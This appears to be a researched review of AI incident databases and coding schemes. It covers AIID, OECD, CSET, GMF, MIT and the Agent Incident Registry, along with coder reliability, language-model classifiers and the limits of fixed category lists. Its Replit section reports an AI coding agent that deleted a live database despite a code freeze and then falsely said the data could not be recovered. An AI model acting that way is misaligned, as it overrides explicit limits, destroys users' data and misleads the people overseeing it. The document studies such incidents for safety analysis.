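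Most lists of AI incidents start from a harmful or nearly harmful event, so they have no obvious place for this withdrawal. An editor could record the jailbreak as a near miss, or as behavior that a tester elicited, a role that Kumar and colleagues include in their registry of AI agents. But that would record the alleged reason for the stop and omit the stop itself. An editor could instead treat the lost access as the harm, but the entry would then be listed with ordinary service outages, and nothing would show that a government had caused it. A separate register of withdrawals would avoid both problems if it recorded who ordered each one, the stated grounds, whether anyone had been harmed, who lost access and what ended the stop.

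## AI incident databases: classifying causes, harms and mechanisms

Companies assign stop codes to their own systems and can consult the logs, but the people who run public databases of AI incidents are usually outsiders who work from news reports, court filings and company statements. They can often establish what harm occurred but have to infer why. Three well-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative; the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor; and AIAAIC, a hand-curated repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

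### Whether near misses count

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly played an important part in harming, or nearly harming, people, property or the environment. The usual test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Incidents are "alleged" because editors record public claims without ruling on them. A danger that has not yet led to an event, such as a theoretical attack in a research paper, is an "issue". Editors proposed this category in 2022 after a backlog of such cases built up in their review queue (*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

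Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident must lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If such harm is only plausible, the event is a "hazard". AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers sudden public events that cause "or potentially" cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

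The table applies these definitions to a factory robot. The power cut and self-shutdown examples come from Atherton and McGregor, while the OECD and AIAAIC columns are interpretations of the published definitions.

| Event | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| It moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident |
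| It detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Probably a hazard | Unclear |
| Researchers show that such robots could move dangerously | Issue | Possibly a hazard | Probably not an incident |

Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the injury. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not qualify. This rule sensibly keeps the database from filling up with routine safety stops, but it also means the database contains few examples of automatic stops that worked.

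Other stops do get recorded. A stop can be the harm itself, as when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance, or the intervention that prevented an injury, as when the worker cut the power. It can also be a "response", the guide's term for an action somebody takes because of an incident, such as suspending the system.

Leaving out near misses would change the totals considerably. According to the AI Incident Database, annotators who applied an early taxonomy to 100 of its incidents found that 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear or unknown. If the database included only realized harm, it would keep between 41 and 85 of the 100, depending on how many of the 44 unclear cases caused harm.

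The databases also collect their cases differently. AIID editors write each record from reports that people submit, and they attach later lawsuits and recalls to the original incident. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models also classify each article, and the event takes the most common label, so an event with three articles is classified as a hazard if two of them describe one. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as separate events.

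*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,200 in AIAAIC. The OECD's methodology page gives two averages for its monitor, around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add more cases in five months than the AIID has in total. The difference is probably due more to definitions and automation than to how much harm each database has found.

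### Goals, Methods and Failures

*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which classifies the technical causes of AI incidents. It is designed for annotators who have only public reports. An annotator records what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certain or "potential" if it is probable, links it to a passage in a report, and can add a comment to explain the choice.

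In one example, Facebook's software translated an Arabic caption meaning "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The news reports make it obvious that the system's goal was translation. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as gender bias in Google Translate, to see what methods those systems used. The annotator uses these incidents and expert knowledge to suggest a method ("neural network") and then possible causes, including "limited training data".

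Annotators who borrow from earlier cases can fill gaps in the reports, but they can also spread mistakes. If the first annotators guess wrongly about how translation software works, later ones will start from that guess. The confidence labels help only if people who count the codes take the labels into account. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential".

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy gives engineers several possible causes to investigate instead of a single root cause. A set of 41 incidents classified with it had an average of 3.8 failure causes each. In the AI Incident Database's GMF listing, the most common known cause is "generalization failure", roughly a system's inability to cope with unfamiliar cases. It is labeled a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of another 24, so a count that ignored these confidence labels would be 92.

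### The CSET harm framework

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies what happened to the victims. Its framework counts something as an AI harm only if a person, organization or thing experiences harm, or potential harm, directly linked to an AI system's behavior. It excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, which hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check.

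CSET divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm is material, mainly injury, financial loss and property damage, and outsiders can verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy, is not directly observable, and CSET's annotators disagreed about it more often. At one Scottish soccer match, an AI-powered camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

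The framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that could reasonably occur, and the version for the AIID adds near misses. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car hits a pedestrian, the incident is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue. The car makes the same mistake in all three cases, so an engineer who studied only harm events would miss useful warnings. The AIID version does not separate actual from possible harm when the harm is intangible, partly because the reports often lack enough detail.

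CSET's annotators also record how much control people had over the system. At the first level, a person must approve the system's actions. At the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and at the third, no person is involved. This comes close to recording whether anyone could have stopped the system, but it doesn't record whether anyone tried.

### The MIT taxonomies

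The MIT AI Risk Repository began as a collection of risks, not incidents. Golpayegani and colleagues count 1,725 risks in it, drawn from 74 earlier frameworks. Coders use its causal taxonomy to record whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether this was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option. The domain taxonomy has seven broad subjects, such as misinformation and malicious use, and about two dozen subdomains.

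These fields are short enough for software to fill in, but they don't always distinguish incidents well. Timing, for example, is little help in a database where most of the systems were already in use. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether analysts can adapt categories for future risks to past incidents.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General incident databases do not consistently record what an AI agent was able to do or which safeguards it bypassed. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record both. Its 487 records come from 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories and court records. They required a retrievable source and a supporting quotation for each record, and set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

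Each case was coded for the AI's role, the outcome and how the case became public. The last category covers attacks in the field, failures without an attacker, responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. The outcome counts as realized harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence.

The main results concern the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involve realized harm. Like the 38% for the whole catalog, this share depends heavily on who publishes and is not a failure rate. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Without that site the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

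How incidents were disclosed also largely explains the seemingly alarming difference in the last column, where harm is much more common in records of fully autonomous agents than in records of assistants.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm in field attacks and failures | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations | Harm in all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
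| Needs approval for important actions | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

More than half of the fully autonomous cases came from real-world use, where most cases involve harm at every level of autonomy. Nearly all the assistant cases came from researchers, whose cases seldom involve harm. More autonomy may well be more dangerous, but these records don't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of where the cases came from.

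The registry is probably most useful as a source of cases to learn from. It includes 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of them harmful, which a security test that only used attacks would miss. It is much weaker on safeguards, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records have no information on how any controls performed, and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all 487. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gave them a commercial interest in how they collected and coded the cases.

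### One deletion, five codings

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had ordered a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had backups and a "one-click restore", according to Dhaka Stream. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog's repost of a news article, also reports that Replit could recover the data.

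| Scheme | Codes for the deletion | What the codes hide |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Code generation; transformer (potential); unsafe exposure or access | Who suffered, and how much |
| CSET | Tangible harm event; damage to property or financial loss; person able to intervene | Why the agent deleted the data |
| MIT | AI; unintentional; after deployment; lack of capability or robustness | The freeze and the agent's access to live data |
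| OECD | Incident; economic or property harm, reputational harm; business affected | The recovery of the data |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted; failure without an attacker; realized harm; semi-autonomous | The recovery of the data |

The MIT codes come from *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the OECD codes come from the OECD's own record. Kumar and colleagues discuss the case, and the code for its route to disclosure follows from their definitions. The GMF and CSET codes are illustrative, since the AIID record has only the MIT classification.

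Under CSET's framework, it is debatable whether a harm event occurred. If the backups restored everything, the lasting damage may have been mostly lost time. Hoffmann and Frase allow organizations to count lost time as tangible harm, but an annotator who did not might find no completed harm. Lemkin was only trying out the tool, but that does not make the event a controlled test, because CSET's annotators do not count tests carried out by users as controlled, according to the AI Incident Database.

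The MIT codes attribute the failure to the agent. But the agent could delete the database only because it had access to it. Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", which suggests that Replit's permissions were at least as good a candidate for the root cause as the agent. GMF has a label for unsafe access. The registry also has a field for tool access, but its value is unknown in this record, as in every other.

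The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes "permanent data loss" and omits the recovery, possibly because the OECD's software writes such text when it adds an event to the monitor. According to the AIID record, the agent's false claim about recovery delayed it. The OECD record also lists the system's tasks as content generation and chatbot interaction, although the harm came from commands that the agent ran.

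None of the five schemes has a dedicated code for whether or how the agent stopped. This is a serious omission because the freeze was a failed attempt to stop the agent from making changes. The data was already gone when Lemkin returned to the project, so apparently nobody interrupted the deletion. The model's stop code may well have recorded a natural end. A coder could enter the freeze in the registry as a guardrail that the agent bypassed. The AIID record carries the label "Responded", but this shows only that somebody took action afterwards.

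Better codes for mechanisms would also make similar cases easier to find. AIID editors linked the Replit deletion to a report, from the same month, that Google's Gemini command-line tool had deleted a user's files. That case is not a variant of the Replit incident, because the two systems differ. The page's automatic list of textually similar incidents is less helpful, since it includes a security robot that drove into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

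### Why the AIID hosts several taxonomies

Sidhu and colleagues report that Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. The database therefore keeps reports and basic facts separate from classifications. Outside groups contribute the taxonomies and remain responsible for them, according to the database's *List of taxonomies*, which currently lists the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies.

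The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for admitting new taxonomies: relevance, scientific rigor, practicality, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and interoperability. A new taxonomy should not substantially duplicate an existing one, its definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and its categories should describe incidents without blaming anyone. The policy favors taxonomies that already cover the incidents they apply to, and groups that will keep classifying new ones.

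Coverage is the weakest point of the current system. The first published version of GMF covered 41 incidents, or 12.4% of the database at the time. The first edition of CSET's taxonomy covered 100 incidents, equal to about 7% of the database's March 2026 total. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries have only the basic facts, and Sidhu and colleagues report that no taxonomy covers the whole database.

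Low coverage is especially a problem when researchers combine taxonomies, for example to see which technical causes lead to physical injury. If GMF and CSET each covered a random 10% of 1,366 incidents, only about 14 incidents would have codes from both.

The workload does not fully explain the gap. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that an annotator needs three to five minutes per incident if suitable labels exist, and 20 to 30 if new ones must also be created. One person could therefore apply GMF to all 1,366 incidents in about 114 hours at five minutes each, or about 680 hours at 30 minutes each. A funded project could manage either, but volunteers would have to keep going as new incidents arrive.

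### One standard or several

The OECD argues on its *AI Incidents* page that reporting should be consistent and interoperable worldwide, so that companies and policymakers can learn from incidents elsewhere. It has a common reporting framework for this purpose and is developing a way for people to submit reports that follow it. Hoffmann and Frase found that the AIID and AIAAIC both showed a steep rise in incidents but had very different totals, probably because their definitions and methods differ. Without a common standard, analysts cannot easily tell how much of such a gap reflects real events.

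The Replit case shows why it is useful to have several taxonomies. An engineer who wants to prevent another deletion would learn more from GMF, while an insurer would learn more from CSET. A single taxonomy would have to favor one of these readers or become very long. AIAAIC's harm taxonomy alone has 9 categories and 69 subcategories, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. A universal standard could also leave the same gap in every database, for example if it had no field for how a system stopped.

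Hoffmann and Frase propose a compromise in which organizations share a core framework, adapt it to their needs and document every change so that others can translate the results. This would work better if software could read the categories, but Golpayegani and colleagues point out that most risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also allows for local differences by letting each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address.

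The best arrangement is probably a common standard for basic facts and several taxonomies for causes and harms. Every database could record in the same way whether harm occurred, whether anybody reversed it, who or what acted, and how the system stopped. This fits Sidhu and colleagues' view that conflicting definitions are a bigger problem than multiple taxonomies. In the Replit deletion, one record describes a permanent loss of data, although the company was able to restore the data. A common field for recovery could reveal this discrepancy, but a translation between the OECD's harm types and CSET's would not.

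## How reliably people and software assign the codes

The Replit deletion has different codes in different databases largely because the databases' lists classify different aspects of an incident. People who apply the same list to the same stop can also disagree, often because they have different information.

A machine operator or test driver who picks a code on the spot saw what happened, but is usually in a hurry and rarely knows the root cause. An engineer at the company can study the logs a week later, but may feel pressure from a manager to favor one answer. Outside annotators don't have that pressure, but they usually see only public reports. A language model works from the same reports or summaries of them, and can apply one set of instructions to thousands of records, but if it misapplies a category, it may repeat the mistake in all of them.

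### Agreement beyond chance

The usual test of reliability is to give the same cases to two annotators who can't see each other's answers. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a flattering measure, because two people who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

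Suppose two annotators sort 100 stops into "software" and "other". They agree on 80, and each marks 70 as "software". If they had assigned the codes at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "software" in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and "other" in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.52. The annotators achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

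A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. On a common scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher ones are "almost perfect", but these labels are only conventions.

The correction for chance matters most when most stops get the same code. If each annotator marks 90 of the 100 stops as "software" and they again agree on 80, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. All 80 agreements are on "software" and none are on "other", so their codes are unreliable for finding the unusual cases.

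Small samples make kappa uncertain. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking derived from incidents. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, was 0.20, but its 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 for two annotators who sorted only 20 incidents into six classes of AI failure. It treats this as strong evidence that the classes are unambiguous, but annotators who would disagree on 14% of all such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. One annotator wrote the study, and the other wrote a work that it cites.

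A high kappa also doesn't show that the codes are correct. Two careful annotators who read the same misleading press release will probably make the same mistake.

### Three readings of California's disengagement reports

California's old disengagement reports gave causes in free text, so they can be used to test how much the coding depends on who does it. Three studies each sorted the causes into different categories.

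Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, trained language-processing software on descriptions that three student workers had labeled. Their taxonomy, adapted from earlier research, has three main categories and nine subcategories. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studied 168 crashes and sorted the 41 disengagements that preceded a collision into five categories of their own. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, let an algorithm group the descriptions by their wording, then named the eight resulting clusters by hand.

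| | Zhang and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14,282 from 2014–2020, with causes tabulated for 9,511 | 41 disengagements before crashes, 2015–2019 | 6,584 from 2023 |
| Largest category | Driving system, 76% | Operator precaution, 46% | "Safety protocol deviations", 54% |
| Other results | Human factors, 20%; environment and other, 5% | Reckless road user, 39%; system problems, none | Seven smaller clusters, several about navigation |

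The most striking difference is for faults in the driving system, at 76% versus none. Much of it comes from the data, because Song and colleagues looked only at disengagements before crashes. In 92% of the 168 crashes, another road user hit the self-driving car, which helps explain why reckless drivers feature heavily.

The categories also contribute to the gap. "Operator precaution" describes the test driver's action without saying what the car did to prompt it. If all 19 precautions and the three "unwanted movements" were responses to system faults, the system's share would rise from zero to 22 of 41, or 54%. Even this extreme recoding would leave a gap of 22 percentage points, which the choice of sample probably explains.

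The 76% also depends on where Zhang and colleagues set the boundaries between categories. They attribute it to errors in perception, localization and mapping, planning, and control, but their table shows that these four account for only 65% of the disengagements. The rest of the 76% comes from a vaguer subcategory called "system general".

Their filters may matter as much. They dropped descriptions of fewer than five words, and the three shortest examples in their paper ("Planner not ready", "Follower Output Invalid" and "Motion planning timed out") all describe system faults. They also excluded Apple and Uber because those companies repeated the same descriptions so often. One of Uber's, "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", would probably have counted as a human factor, so the two filters may have pushed the result in opposite directions.

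Repetition was also a problem in 2023. Companies reused their own templates, so Ward found only 312 unique descriptions in the 6,584 reports, an average of 21 reports per description. Ward clustered the unique descriptions and then assigned each report to its description's cluster. A decision about one common description could therefore move hundreds of reports to a different cluster.

Ward's results are closer to Zhang and colleagues' than the category names suggest. In Ward's largest cluster, 1,926 reports describe cars that predicted wrongly and then planned an unsatisfactory movement. Zhang and colleagues would probably have assigned most of these to the driving system as well. But another of Ward's clusters combines software failures with bad weather, which Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy would separate.

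None of the three studies reports a kappa for its causes. Zhang and colleagues give their three workers quality scores of about 0.98, but these were calculated by a different method, and the workers' main task was to mark which words in a description expressed a cause or an effect. The software scored 0.90 out of 1 on that task. When a single model also had to assign the subcategory, the best score was 0.75. Ward chose the number of clusters using a statistic that measures how well separated they are, not whether a second person would have given them the same names.

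A proper comparison would apply all three sets of categories to the same reports. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the difference between Ward's results and the earlier ones comes from changes in the cars.

### Annotators of AI incidents

Outsiders who classify AI incidents have longer texts to work from, but they face similar problems. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators independently classify each incident under the CSET taxonomy, colleagues review the results, and a random selection goes through quality control. The page warns that mistakes still happen. Of the 100 incidents it summarizes, 22 had unknown or unclear causes within the AI system, and 24 had an unknown or unclear level of intent.

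*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to a case. The paper also distinguishes facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover, for example because someone destroyed the logs. Mandatory reporting could help only with the first kind.

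Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry. The reviewer could see the first person's labels, so this was a check for errors and not an independent test. They therefore report no agreement statistic, which is right because a reviewer who sees a plausible label is likely to accept it, and kappa would have been too high.

Coding can be more reliable when the list is short and the coders have good information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 production incidents into four root-cause categories, using a rulebook they had revised after a pilot. When they recoded 31 of the incidents, about 90% of the labels matched and kappa was 0.89 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.00). This is good evidence that engineers can apply the rulebook consistently, but outsiders with only news reports might apply the same list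 less reliably.

### Language models as classifiers

Recent tests suggest that language models can code incident records about as consistently as people do. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to classify how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. Two people then labeled 300 of the records without seeing the model's answers or each other's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model, could pick out incidents that matched a precise question about injuries from self-driving vehicles or about chatbots and self-harm.

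| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to AI incidents | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Injuries from self-driving vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |

In all three tasks, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. This can happen if the model is simply better at predicting the most common reading of a category, even when that reading is wrong. Suppose two people each depart from the most common reading of a yes-or-no category in 10% of cases and a model does so in 2%, all independently. The people will agree with each other in 82% of cases, and the model will agree with each of them in about 88%.

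Popchanovska and colleagues also coded responses rather than causes. News reports usually state a ban or a lawsuit explicitly but often don't state the cause of a failure, so these figures may overstate how reliably reasons can be coded. Even for responses, the two people chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 of the 300 records. Kappa between them was 0.76 overall but fell to 0.17 for one category, protections against conflicts of interest.

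Their test also did not cover the earlier step in which a model extracted the responses from each article. The annotators saw only the model's list. A different model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles and rated 87% of them faithful. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of the person making the claim. If an article reports that a company "says it has fixed" a fault, but the extract records only that the company fixed it, everyone who codes the extract may agree on the wrong answer.

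In the vehicle task, Mengesha and colleagues found that people agreed well on whether the relevant harm had occurred (0.80), but the model agreed with them much less (0.51), a weakness not visible in the overall figures. This is probably because the raters could answer "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and the model had instructions to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. Both of those answers rule out a match, so confusing them does not affect the final decision.

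Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check. Only three people rated the vehicle incidents and four rated the chatbot incidents, and the model ran once. In one comparison, the model and a human rater agreed perfectly (kappa = 1.00), which is suspicious because the rater may have seen the model's labels.

Rare categories are harder for models. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) describes a small Llama model that sorted accounts of road crashes into seven classes of hazardous driving. It was right in 80% of cases, but its average score across the classes was only 0.46 out of 1 because it often labeled crashes from rare classes as the most common one. In *Enhancing Traffic Accident Classifications* (2025), a larger but still modest model was given one example of each main type of accident and matched only 44% of the human labels. The best models of 2026 would probably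 do better, but anyone who uses one to find unusual failures should still test it on those failures separately.

### Operators and drop-down menus

People who were present at a stop know things that no annotator can recover, but they often don't record them. *Why do Users Kill HPC Jobs?* (2018) examines the reasons that users of a high-performance computing system gave for ending their jobs early. Users gave no useful reason for 73.74% of these jobs, partly because a few of them consistently failed to give one. The study recommends showing a realistic example next to each reason and collecting technical data automatically, so that software can infer a likely cause when the user doesn't give one.

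Maintenance workers have similar difficulties when they assign codes to repairs. *Categorization Errors for Data Entry in Maintenance Work-Orders*, by Sexton, Hodkiewicz and Brundage, explains that a technician recalls the symptoms and their causes, then searches the menu for categories that fit. The right code comes to mind at once for a routine job, but for an unusual one the technician keeps searching until something matches or time runs out, and may then choose "miscellaneous" and type an explanation.

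In one theory from psychology, the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the combined weight of all the options. If the correct code has a weight of 3 and two similar codes have a weight of 1 each, a technician picks the correct one 60% of the time (3/5). Adding three more similar codes, each with a weight of 1, lowers this to about 38% (3/8). A longer list of codes can therefore make the data worse, even if every new code is accurate.

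Software that cleans up the records may preserve the original mistakes. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) describes a language model that corrected and completed the codes on wind turbine work orders. In a check of 800 records, 439 of the model's decisions failed, in 330 of the records. Some failed because the model had kept an existing code for the wrong part of the turbine, and others because it had chosen a more specific code than the technician's notes supported.

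The model also confused what technicians did with why they did it. In one case, they corrected an excessive oil level in a gearbox during annual maintenance. The visit was routine, but that job was meant to fix a problem. A factory faces the same ambiguity when it has to decide whether downtime was planned.

### Random and motivated error

Random coding errors tend to make differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose software causes 60% of one fleet's stops and 40% of another's, and coders choosing between "software" and "other" pick the wrong code in 20% of cases. The coded shares will be 56% and 44%, so a gap of 20 percentage points shrinks to 12. Collecting more reports won't restore the gap, but an analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it.

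Random errors can also make a rare cause look common. At the same error rate, a cause responsible for 5% of stops will appear in 23% of the reports, because coders have far more opportunities to apply the code wrongly than to miss it.

Motivated errors push totals in the direction that suits the coder. If the first company recodes 40% of its software stops as "weather", its software share drops from 60% to 36%, which looks better than the second company's 40%. Kappa does not protect against this, because two employees who follow the same self-serving instruction will agree almost perfectly.

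Unintentional and motivated errors also need different remedies. Sexton and colleagues deliberately study only unintentional errors, for which clearer menus, training and more time are sensible remedies. Catching motivated errors requires comparing the codes with a record that the coder doesn't control, such as a machine's log.

Song and colleagues matched California's collision reports with its annual disengagement reports and found that some disengagements before crashes appeared only in the collision reports, so the annual totals were incomplete. The companies may have left these disengagements out to improve their figures, made clerical errors, or decided that the definition did not cover them.

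When analysts can't tell whether coding errors raise or lower a figure, they can calculate how much the doubtful codes could change it. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records in which the AI's role was debatable. With the labels they chose, 33% of the cases in which an agent acted involved realized harm. Reassigning all the doubtful records to make that share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%.

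## Whether fixed lists miss new kinds of failure

Even coders who agree perfectly can choose only from the entries on their list. Critics of fixed lists argue that this hides new kinds of failure. A coder may force a new failure into a code that doesn't fit, or put it under "other", where it is hard to find among unrelated cases, or nobody may record it at all because no entry prompts anyone to look for it. A later reader can still recover a miscoded failure if somebody wrote down what happened, but not a failure that nobody logged.

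### Codes that don't fit

The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of problems with medical devices, in which each report has one of three event types: malfunction, injury or death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices that use AI. Of these, 857 were coded as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths, but some of the codes conflict with the reports' written descriptions.

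Both deaths concern users of a blood glucose monitor. "Death" is the right code only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have caused the death. One death turned out to be unrelated to the device, and in the other case the user's husband gave no indication that it was involved. Another report concerns a wrongly negative heart analysis by the company HeartFlow. The patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent referral. The report has the code "injury", although HeartFlow traced the error to a human analyst, not its software. The glucose monitor also accounts for 231 of the malfunctions, many of which were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

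Babic and colleagues treat these as misclassifications. The HeartFlow code is defensible as a record of what happened to the patient, but a single field can't also record what part the device played. User error is also not a new kind of failure. These cases are good evidence that the event types fit AI devices badly, but weaker evidence that the event types miss new kinds of failure.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has a more detailed list of device problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the list has 27 top-level categories, one of which covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. A count at that level combines program crashes with cases where a model misreads images from an unfamiliar scanner. The coding guide that IMDRF (2026) published in February includes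 a worked example of AI software that failed on a chest X-ray, which should at least help coders code similar failures the same way.

### What "other" hides

Coding a reason as "other" is more accurate than giving it the wrong code, but it mixes all the unlisted reasons together. Sidhu and colleagues argue that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list organized by technology and written before transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models. They offer this as an illustration and give no count to support it. The claim is plausible for a list of methods, but a list of harms should go out of date more slowly, because a broken arm or a stolen deposit fits the same entry whatever technology caused it.

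New lists can have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues sorted 487 agent incidents by how they began into eight families, such as misuse, malicious components and "other". They designed the scheme for this kind of incident, yet 113 records, or 23%, ended up under "other". That label doesn't show how many kinds of failure those records contain, but they kept the original wording for each record, so somebody could still find out.

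### Estimating the chance of a new kind

A formula known as the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a log has yet to reveal. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing. For a log of stops, the formula is:

chance that the next stop is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of stops

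If 400 stops contain 10 kinds that occurred once each, the estimated chance that the next stop is of a new kind is 10/400, or 2.5%. The reasoning is that if an engineer took each stop out of the log in turn and checked whether its kind appeared among the other 399, exactly ten would look new, one for each kind that occurred once. Dividing 1 by the estimate gives an expected wait of about 40 more stops until the next new kind.

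The estimate is rough when the log is short. *STADS* cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of events. For 400 stops, this guarantees only that the typical error is below 5 percentage points, twice the estimate. The real error is probably much smaller, but chance could easily have produced six or fourteen one-off kinds instead of ten.

The formula also needs written descriptions, because a fixed list can group several one-off kinds under a single code. Say the company's list has nine named codes, each with at least 20 stops, and an "other" code with 12. The ten one-off kinds are all in "other", along with two stops of an eleventh kind. An analyst who counts only the codes will find none that occurred once and will estimate the chance of a new kind at zero, whereas reading the 12 descriptions would give an estimate of 2.5%.

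Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only raise the count in each, so merged categories give a lower bound on how much is poorly covered. They tested this on data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities, such as walking, by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 distinct states, and a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples.

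Dividing failures too finely is also a mistake. If analysts treat every description as unique, every stop counts as a new kind and the estimate stays at 100%. Grouping failures by the fix that would prevent them is a sensible compromise, since the purpose is to learn what still needs fixing.

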